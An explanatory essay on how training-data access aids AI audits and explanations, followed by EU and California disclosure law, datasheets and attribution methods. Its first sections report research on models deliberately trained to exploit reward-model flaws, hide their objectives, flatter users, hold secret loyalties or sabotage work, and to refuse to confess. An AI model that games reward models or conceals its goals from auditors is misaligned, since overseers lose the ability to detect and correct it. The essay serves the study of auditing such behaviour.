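In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described an audit of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They made up 52 flaws in reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. The flaws included a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and a penalty for advising people to see a doctor. A language model wrote documents that treated these flaws as real, including company memos, webinar transcripts and abstracts of papers. The researchers continued pretraining Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit 47 of the flaws and not to reveal the reason.

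The model also came to exploit the other five flaws, although this later training never rewarded it for doing so, and it exploited new flaws described only in a prompt. Marks and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. When they repeated the training without the documents, the model showed much less of this behaviour. This counterfactual retraining confirms that the documents were a cause of the behaviour, so the auditors had a correct answer to find.

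The auditors had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list any other habits with the same cause. This habit was one of the five flaws left out of the later training, so the fine-tuning data contained no examples of it. A report counted as correct if it traced the habit to what the model had learned about flaws in reward models and listed more than 90% of the flaws.

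Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The sample had 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text, about 70,000 fine-tuning examples and about 10,000 high-scoring outputs from reinforcement learning. About 450 of the pretraining sequences, or one in 10,000, came from the invented documents. The fourth team had black-box access, so it could only send the model messages and read its answers.

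| Team | Access | What led it to the documents | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single researcher | Weights and data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| That researcher's former teammates | Weights and data | Sparse autoencoder and questioning | 11 | 31 |
| A team asked not to use autoencoders | Weights (unused) and data | Questioning and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
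| Researchers from outside Anthropic | Black-box only | Never found them | 14+ | 70+ |

The single researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features in a sparse autoencoder became active. After going through almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about flaws in reward models. The training passages that activated it most included the invented documents.

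The former teammates started by listing the model's strange answers. They found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film, and then examined similar features. Eventually they put all the odd behaviours they had found into one prompt, and the feature for reward-model flaws was the eighth most active on that prompt.

The team without autoencoders questioned the model and sometimes got around its training to keep quiet. Some answers mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, the fictional source of the flaws. The team planned to search the data for these terms, which would have worked, but it found one of the invented documents slightly sooner by luck, when it searched for Carlos Mendoza, a made-up name it had noticed in the reinforcement learning data. The name appeared in both places probably because language models tend to reuse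 the same few names.

The outside team identified less than 15% of the behaviours and never found the right cause. It came close at times, such as when it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When asked directly about the Oxford study, the model could describe it and list all 52 flaws. That question would have been enough, but the team had no particular reason to ask it.

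### Whether the data made the difference

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, states that "training data access proved crucial in our game." The result is less clear, because the outside team lacked the weights as well as the data.

The fairest comparison is between the outside team and the team that avoided autoencoders. The latter could have used the weights but only exchanged messages with the model, as the outside team did, so the main difference in their access was the data. The team with the data succeeded in 10 researcher-hours, while the outside team failed after more than 70. But the teams also differed in size and background, and the successful one came from Anthropic. With only one team on each side, it is impossible to know how much these differences mattered.

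The time of 1.5 hours is not typical either. The organisers had planned a single team with autoencoders, but they split it in two after one member, working from New York, solved the game before most of the others in California had woken up. The fastest time in the table is therefore one person's, and it is listed as a separate team's only because that person solved the game so quickly.

No team had the weights without the data, so the game can't show whether studying the model's internals would have been enough. Both teams that used autoencoders trained them on the supplied data, including the invented documents, and used the same data to interpret the features. Marks and colleagues point out that this amounts to training data attribution in two steps, first from a behaviour to a feature, then from the feature to the text.

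Anthropic has since repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and published the resulting model with its training data. Simple black-box methods again failed to reveal the objective. An autoencoder feature from the original Llama, which was not trained on the invented documents, was active when the new model exploited the flaws. The feature was related to reinforcement learning, which would have been a useful hint. But nobody ran a blind audit of this model, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have noticed the feature or understood it.

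The data also helped auditors rule out explanations. Without it, the outside team could not rule out that someone had trained the model to show each odd habit. Anyone with the fine-tuning data could check, and would have found ordinary-looking conversations that did not demonstrate all of the habits.

### Semantic search as an audit tool

After the game, Marks and colleagues tested whether an auditor could have found the documents without using the model at all. They used semantic search, in which a small separate model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search compares the query's list $q$ with each document's list $d$, typically with the formula

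$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

and ranks the documents by the result.

They searched for "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors", the sentence that the single researcher had given the model, and one of the invented documents was the 20th result. An auditor reading the pretraining sequences in random order would need to read roughly 10,000 to find one.

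Semantic search found the same documents from the same sentence without access to the model. This changed how they interpreted the autoencoder's success. They had first thought it revealed something the model had learned but would not disclose, but perhaps the feature had simply responded to text about AI behaviour.

But semantic search failed for other queries. Suppose each list has only two numbers, for how much a text is about AI and how much it is about cooking. Every ordinary recipe, including one for a chocolate omelette, is then (0, 1), and an invented article about reward models that favour chocolate might be (3, 4). If an auditor searches with the omelette recipe, the article has a similarity of 0.8 and ranks below every ordinary recipe, since those have a similarity of 1. If the auditor searches for odd AI behaviour, at (1, 0), the article has a similarity of 0.6 and ranks above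 the recipes, which have 0.

Real lists are much longer, but Marks and colleagues found the same pattern. Descriptions of a flaw, such as "recommending popular movies", often led to the documents, but answers in which the model exploited a flaw usually did not unless they mentioned AI. Keyword search was even less effective, working for phrases such as "AI model" but finding nothing useful for most combinations of words describing a flaw.

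Autoencoders were useful for some of these answers. In one, the model said that wedding rings are made of gold and needlessly added gold's atomic number. According to the invented documents, reward models score such additions highly. Out of a million features, one for reward-model flaws was the 18th most active over the whole exchange. An auditor could also have found such features without a strange answer. On the marker that opens the assistant's turn, 83 features were active in more than 90% of ordinary conversations. An auditor could review them all in an afternoon, and two of them were about reward-model flaws.

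The model had therefore connected the invented documents to situations they did not resemble, and this connection could be found only by studying the model. According to Anthropic, switching the features for reward-model flaws on and off shows that they caused the model to add chocolate to the omelette. The full paper qualifies this claim. It reports that features often had large effects, but that for some flaws strengthening the feature made the behaviour *less* likely, which the researchers could not explain.

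The researchers already knew the answer when they ran most of these comparisons, and an auditor who didn't know it might not think of the queries that worked. The exception is the sentence about concerning behaviours, which a blind auditor had chosen.

A more serious limitation is that the cause was written out in the data. Marks and colleagues expect that real objectives will more often come from a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data and may never be stated. The invented documents were also stored next to each other, so finding one led to several more. Semantic search would not help with the lists of numbers that gave a student model a preference for wolves, because nothing in them is about wolves.

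### An automated investigator

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Marks, trentbrick and colleagues avoided this limit in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* by giving the same game to an investigator agent, a language model that could chat with the audited model, search its training data and inspect autoencoder features. Each run starts without any memory of earlier ones, so the researchers could repeat the game many times and change the agent's tools.

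The investigator solved the game in 13% of single runs. When another agent pooled the findings of many runs and directed further work, the success rate rose to 42%. Single runs often failed because the investigator settled on an early idea and stopped looking for others. The training site DAIR.AI adds in its summary, also titled *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, that some runs failed because the investigator ignored the pretraining data, which contained the answer.

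Pooling may have helped less than it could have. If ten independent runs each have a 13% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 75% of the time. In reading-group notes on the study, Boyer (2025) mentions a version that starts with ten reports. If the 42% figure comes from that version, the pooling agent probably received a report with the right answer fairly often but failed to recognise it.

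The choice of tools made a large difference. According to Boyer, the most successful set of tools found the cause in 44% of runs, and the investigator seemed to need either semantic search or an interpretability tool. This suggests that searching the data directly was not essential. But the interpretability tools depended on the data too, and they worked much better when researchers built them from the pretraining text alone than when they added the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data. The human teams' autoencoders had shown the same pattern. Marks and colleagues suspect that even a small amount of chat data makes separate features of the assistant merge into one vague feature.

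The researchers developed the investigator on this same game, so its success rates may be higher than they would be on other models. The investigator is also a poor substitute for a person in some ways, because it has trouble keeping track of a long investigation.

### AuditBench

It is hard to generalise from one model with one objective. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user or promote themselves in most conversations. Others argue against AI regulation when the subject comes up, or are secretly loyal to a country.

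Sheshadri and colleagues gave each behaviour to four models. Two learned it from conversations that showed the behaviour, and two from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which a model had shown it. The researchers then used a weaker or a stronger method to train each model not to confess. They report that without this step, models trained on documents admitted to their behaviour in about 51% of tests and those trained on conversations in about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

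An automated investigator had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was correct.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three ways of getting the model to write something other than a normal answer | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
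| Records of conversations held by a different auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Black-box tools were the most successful. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but they made little difference for models that had learned from conversations. The gain was much larger for one document-trained model that opposed AI regulation. Ordinary chat never revealed this opposition, but an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, led the investigator to it in 88% of attempts.

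None of the tools searched the training data, so AuditBench can't show how much such access would have helped. Sheshadri and colleagues have published the data, so someone could test this by adding a search tool. The task also differed from the one in Anthropic's game, because the investigator had to identify the hidden behaviour but not its cause in training. Anthropic set a similar task in January 2026, when a person working with an automated agent had to pick out, from a group of five models, the three trained to sabotage work. They identified all three, but these models did not try to hide the sabotage.

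One of the AuditBench tools did recover a trace of the training data. One model had learned to give only enthusiastic feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. An investigator that never mentioned Anthropic saw nothing unusual. The tool had the model write typical user messages, and in some of them the user claimed to work at Anthropic, because the model's training conversations had included such users. The investigator sent these messages back to the model and noticed the enthusiastic replies. Someone with the training conversations could have seen the pattern by reading a few of them.

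Useful evidence did not always lead to a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output alone contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but hardly helped the investigator. The investigator often used a good tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat, followed false leads, or saw the behaviour without realising that it was the hidden one. The earlier investigator similarly wasted its access to training data in the runs where it ignored the pretraining text.

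### How the test model was trained

How a model had learned its behaviour strongly affected how easy it was to audit. The best AuditBench tool identified the behaviour in over 80% of attempts on models trained on documents, but was only slightly better than ordinary chat on those trained on conversations. Its advantage largely disappeared after the stronger training against confessing. The models may also have shown their behaviours to different degrees, which would itself make some of them easier to audit.

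Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They made 61 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have some fault so that they can study it. Each had about a billion weights and one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

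Six of the methods added the quirk to a finished model by training it on example conversations, documents or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, each either alone or mixed equally with unrelated data. The seventh method was meant to be more realistic. It repeated part of OLMo's original preference training with some of the examples changed to favour the quirk, which was possible because OLMo's training data are public.

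They then tried to identify the quirks with four tools that read or change a model's internal activity. Even among models that showed a quirk equally often, success varied widely with the training method. The ranking of the training methods also differed between quirks, and sometimes between OLMo and a Gemma model. The realistic method usually produced some of the hardest models to interpret.

Quirks that models learned from other models were even harder to detect. The researchers trained 96 students on the answers of teachers that had a quirk, using a different model family for the student to avoid subliminal learning. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in their students. When the teacher had learned from preference pairs, the oracles identified the quirk in its students only 5.6% of the time. Szablewski and colleagues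 suggest that directly trained models may be easier to interpret partly because their training text is written in an unnatural style, while students learn from their teachers' ordinary answers. Those answers do show the quirk, so reading them might have revealed it when the oracles did not, but the researchers did not test this.

The source of the data mattered even when the quirk and the training method stayed the same. Models that learned to mention submarines from newly generated text were generally harder to interpret than ones that learned to do so from existing conversations. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo models using activation oracles, the quirk became clearly harder to identify in two, easier in two, and stayed about as hard in four. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but this was tested only on the cake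 quirk, which was hard to identify anyway.

These models are tiny by current standards, and their quirks are much simpler than a hidden objective. The tools also worked best when the researchers could compare a model with a version that lacked the quirk, but an auditor of a commercial model often has no such version. High success rates on models with deliberately trained quirks may therefore be weak evidence that the tools can find faults that arise by accident.

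*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted. An automated system looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use, then edited the prompts to see what had triggered it. Other agents had to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that had only read the conversation. The training data might not reveal what in a prompt triggers a behaviour either.

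## Disclosure of training data and its use in explanations

The audit teams that had training data got it from the model's developers. Everyone else depends on what developers publish. The European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 now require developers to publish some information about the data. The EU rule is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights. California also argues that disclosure helps people work out where a system's biases and limitations come from, which is closer to explaining its outputs.

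### The European summary

Article 53 of the AI Act requires anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, to publish a summary of what it trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum. The summary has to cover every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, and models with freely available weights are not exempt. Among other things, a provider must give:

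- the amount of text, as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion
- the names of large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type used in training
- whether it has licensed data from rightsholders, and of what type (text, images and so on)
- for websites it scraped itself, a list of the top 10% of domains by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer)
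- whether it trained on its users' data
- the names of any general-purpose models on the market that it used to generate training data.

It doesn't have to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources.

The last item on the list is probably the most useful for explaining a model's behaviour. After training on a Qwen model's answers, a Llama model in Conmy's experiments began denying facts that the Chinese government censors. Someone who noticed the denials and read in a summary that the training data came from Qwen would have a good hypothesis to test. But if the data came from the provider's own unreleased model, the summary may describe that model only in general terms.

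The 3% threshold is less helpful, because a dataset's size is a poor guide to its effect. At 500 tokens each, the 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o malicious would total about 3 million tokens, or 0.00003% of a 10-trillion-token training set. A provider that included such a dataset would at most have to describe it in general terms, and readers could not infer the risk from a description such as "programming questions with answers".

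The summary would not have explained ChatGPT's goblins either. Its template has a place to mention human or AI feedback used in reinforcement learning, but the provider does not have to reveal which answers it rewarded. The template also leaves out documents that a model looks up while answering, unless the model learns from them. The Commission acknowledges that such documents may significantly influence outputs, and lets providers describe them voluntarily.

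A company that modifies someone else's model only has to summarise the data it added and refer readers to the original model's summary for the rest. This works only if the original summary exists. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One of the few they found was for Bielik, a Polish model based on one of Mistral's, so its readers could learn about the data added for Bielik but not about the data used to train Mistral's model.

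Blankvoort and colleagues scored five documents against 242 questions. Their transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and their usefulness score measures whether readers can find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
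| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft had not labelled its document as the legally required summary, although the structure was similar. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft said that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

These scores measure how well a developer filled in the template, and a good score doesn't mean a reader could explain the model's behaviour. Bria got full marks in several sections partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little information.

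The search took place before the EU's AI Office could enforce the rules. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Office's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office will check whether a summary is adequate, but not whether a particular work was in the training data.

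### California's law

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that developers must disclose information on 12 topics. These include where the datasets came from, how many data points they contain, what purpose they serve, when the developer collected them, and whether and why it cleaned or processed them.

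The question about cleaning covers information that the EU template mostly omits, since the template addresses the removal of illegal content but not selection to improve a model's abilities. This information could help explain a model's behavior. If developers had disclosed that they filtered out comments containing only numbers, people might have understood sooner why GPT-3 responded strangely to some Reddit usernames. But a developer can probably satisfy the law with a much vaguer answer.

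OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad sources: public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Because the description is the same for every system, it can't explain why one model behaves differently from another. For example, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins far more often than its predecessors, but the disclosure lists the same sources for all of them.

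xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". It also objects that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California replies that it asks only for high-level facts about a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, likewise calls the law "modest on its face".

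A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. One of its judges asked California's lawyer what would limit the state's power to demand information. As of 28 November the court had not ruled, so developers still had to make the required disclosures. Lawfare notes that the decision could also affect other AI transparency laws, because it may settle how strictly courts review them.

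The two sides can't both be entirely right about how much these summaries reveal. If a phrase like "data from partners" is vague enough to protect a company's secrets, it won't help anyone explain an output. A more detailed summary would help more with explanations, but it would also strengthen xAI's objection.

### High-risk systems and datasheets

The AI Act requires much more for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or credit assessment. Under Article 10, developers must examine their data for biases and gaps, and the data must be sufficiently representative of the people and setting the system is for. Developers must also document where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it.

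These rules would probably have helped in several of the case reports. A developer who examined the two hospitals' chest X-rays for bias would probably have noticed that pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in the other's, and could have predicted from this that a model might learn to recognise the hospital. The rules would have been less help with the asthma records, because nothing in the data showed that asthma patients had gone to intensive care.

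However, the documentation goes to regulators, not to the public, and the obligations do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment also gives developers broader permission to process personal data to detect bias. This removes an obstacle, because a developer can't check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to which group.

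Much of this documentation resembles a datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al.), first circulated in 2018, proposed the format by analogy with the sheets that come with electronic components. A dataset's creators answer a standard list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and what it should and shouldn't be used for.

A datasheet for the pneumonia records would have been the natural place to note that normal heart rates appear as zero, which puzzled the researchers who found the flat curve. But a datasheet can only contain what its writers know. The makers of the PASCAL photograph collection could have noted that the pictures came from Flickr, but presumably not that a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in the corner, since no one had noticed. A datasheet also describes a dataset before anyone has trained a model on it,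 so its writers can't know which of two classifiers will use the tag.

### Whether "open source" should include the data

Documentation matters less if anyone can download and inspect the data. Whether they can is part of the argument over the term "open source AI". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights and the code, including the training code. They don't have to release the training data, only enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

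The Open Source Initiative doesn't require developers to share their training data because they often can't do so legally, for example when the data include medical records. It argues that such a requirement would exclude most useful models. Critics reply that training data play the role that source code plays in ordinary software, so people can't properly study or change a model without them. The Free Software Foundation holds that an AI application isn't free unless its training data are free too, though it accepts that there can be good moral reasons to withhold data such as medical records.

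The critics have the better argument when the goal is to explain outputs. A substantially equivalent system may do about as well on average, but even training runs on exactly the same data can differ on individual answers, so explaining why a model gave a particular answer requires that model's own data. Most of the detailed work on counting and tracing text used OLMo or the models trained on the Pile, because their developers published the data. This doesn't settle what "open source" should mean, since people also use open models for purposes that don't require explaining them.

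Developers of the leading models mostly share neither their training data nor much information about them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 to 40 in a year, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 2025 edition added new questions and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Training data were among the weakest areas in all three editions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports low scores for how companies acquire their data and for what the data contain.

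Some of the decline in transparency scores reflects a real drop in disclosure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025.

### What auditors need

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should see more than the public does, under conditions of confidentiality. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will mostly find the failures they think to look for. With access to the weights, they can also use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities, or study its internal activity. Casper and colleagues add a third kind of access, "outside-the-box",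 which includes documentation, training data, code and the results of the developer's own tests. This material can help an auditor decide what to test.

Blind audits partly support the view that auditors need more than black-box access. In Anthropic's auditing game, the only team that failed was the one limited to black-box access. But in AuditBench, tools that only exchanged messages with the model did best at identifying hidden behaviours. Black-box access may often be enough to discover what a model does, and auditors need other kinds of access more when they have to establish why it does it.

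Developers object to handing over their training data for several reasons. Web pages and users' conversations contain personal information. A developer licensed to train on a newspaper's archive may not be allowed to share it, and giving an auditor a copy of other copyrighted text may create new legal problems. Companies also treat their choice of data as a trade secret.

There is also far too much data to read. Ten trillion tokens is roughly 7.5 trillion words, which would take one person about 57,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

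A developer could give auditors a random sample instead, which would reduce all of these problems. If a fraction $p$ of the documents is relevant, the chance that a sample of $n$ documents includes at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If one document in 10,000 is relevant, the auditors need to randomly sample about 30,000 documents for a 95% chance of including a relevant one. If only 320 of the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches are relevant, they need about 30 million. Random sampling is therefore a good way to learn what most of a training set is like, but it is poorly suited to finding the rare documents behind an odd behaviour.

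Supervised search is a better compromise for rare documents. The data stay on the developer's computers. The auditor sends queries and receives counts or short extracts, while the developer or a third party keeps a log. OLMoTrace already searches trillions of tokens in seconds, so the technology is good enough. Casper and colleagues also suggest letting auditors work on the developer's premises, with legal penalties for leaks. They note that auditors in other industries routinely handle confidential information.

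Under Article 74 of the AI Act, regulators can get full access to the training data of high-risk systems, including remotely, where they need it for their work. For general-purpose models, the Commission only recommends a much weaker form of disclosure, in which providers tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped and trained on a website that isn't on their published list.

Search can't find a cause that no text mentions, as when lists of numbers gave a model a preference for wolves. To find this kind of cause, an auditor would need to run calculations on the model and the data together, such as gradient comparisons, on the developer's computers, or have the developer run them. This could be easier to reconcile with privacy than search, because the auditor can receive the result without reading anyone's text. But it is more expensive, and the auditor has to trust that the developer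 used the right model and data.

### What people affected by a decision can ask for

EU law gives people who are refused a loan or a contract some right to find out what counted against them. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although the customer's credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires. Another court then asked the EU's highest court what the firm had to provide.

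In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 on what a firm must tell a customer about an automated credit assessment. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, explains that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggests that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

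Suppose a credit check gives 3 points for each year at the same address, takes off 4 for each missed payment, and requires 10 points. A customer with two years at their address and one missed payment gets

$$3 \times 2 - 4 \times 1 = 2$$

and is refused. With no missed payment the score would be 6, which is still too low. With five years at the address it would be 11, which is enough. The customer now knows that their address history mattered more than the missed payment, and can complain if the firm got the address history wrong.

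The firm can find this out without the training data, by running the finished model again with different inputs. In Dretske's terms, the explanation covers the triggering cause (the customer's details) but leaves out the structuring cause (the training).

The training data would matter if the customer wanted to challenge the rule itself. For example, the 4-point deduction for a missed payment may have come from fitting the model to records from a recession, or to people in quite different circumstances. The press release does not mention training data, and it describes the right in terms of the customer's own data. Someone could argue that "the procedure and principles actually applied" include where the weights came from, but that would be a strained reading of the judgment.

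The court's approach to secrecy could also be useful for training data. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A country can't exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule. Training records contain a lot of other people's data, so the same arrangement would let someone independent check a claim about the records without publishing them.

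### Whether information about training data helps users

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, tested explanations for ordinary users that described a system's training data instead of how the system worked. They first asked people what they would want to know about the training data, then showed them explanations for four systems. The explanations affected how much people trusted a system and helped them judge whether it was fair.

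This is encouraging, but trust and perceived fairness are opinions about a system as a whole. Someone who learns that a system that predicts reoffending was trained mostly on data about young men may reasonably trust it less when it assesses an older woman, but they still don't know whether it got her case wrong.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) measured people's performance instead of their opinions. Their 320 lay participants and 11 experts saw a photograph with the label an image classifier had given it, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap of the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the label, and others saw the most similar photographs from the training set.

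Heatmaps were no more effective than the similar photographs. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone, probably because a heatmap can highlight a dog's ears without showing which breeds have ears like that. A few labelled photographs of the breed let people make the comparison themselves.

Similar training photographs can help people judge a classifier's label even if they did not influence the classifier's choice. A picture from a field guide might do just as well. For one of the classifiers that Koh and Liang studied, some of the training pictures that most helped it recognise a clownfish were of dogs. Showing users those pictures would have explained the model's behaviour more faithfully but been much less helpful to them.

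The difference between similarity and influence matters in practice when money is involved, as in music. In *Exploring Musical Roots*, Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024) developed a way to find training recordings that resemble a piece of generated music, partly so that users can avoid copying someone by accident. A close match is enough for that purpose but not for deciding whom to pay, because similarity alone can't establish that a recording influenced the output (*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, 2026). MIT's work on image generators suggests that when the training set is large, there may be no single influential work to find.

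Asking users won't settle this either. *AI-tribution*, a 2026 study, involved 26 users of music models. Users can say whether they find an attribution interesting or would act on it, but they cannot tell whether the song they are shown affected the generated music.

Methods designed to estimate influence can also go wrong in ways a user would never notice. *ARIA* (2026) found that some of them return nearly the same tracks whatever piece of music they are asked about. To see how this happens, put the scores in a table with a row for each generated piece $i$ and a column for each training track $j$. If the scores are roughly

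$$S_{ij} \approx a_i b_j$$

then every row puts the tracks in the same order. One piece might give three tracks the scores 9, 3 and 1, and another piece 18, 6 and 2. The first track wins both times because it scores highly for everything, and a royalty system based on these scores would keep paying the same few musicians.

A singular value decomposition, which splits a table into simple patterns of this form, reveals the problem when one pattern accounts for nearly all of the table. This check needs only the scores, so an auditor could run it without hearing any of the music. On a model small enough to retrain, *ARIA*'s checks ranked four attribution methods in the same order as retraining did. The checks can't show that a particular attribution is correct, but a musician or a court could reasonably ask for them before relying on an attribution.

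Developers can avoid some of the difficulty by changing how a system produces music. If the system generates each piece from particular recordings supplied for that piece, it can log which ones it used. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* calls this input-based attribution. The log is much easier to verify than an influence estimate, but it leaves out whatever the model learned in training.
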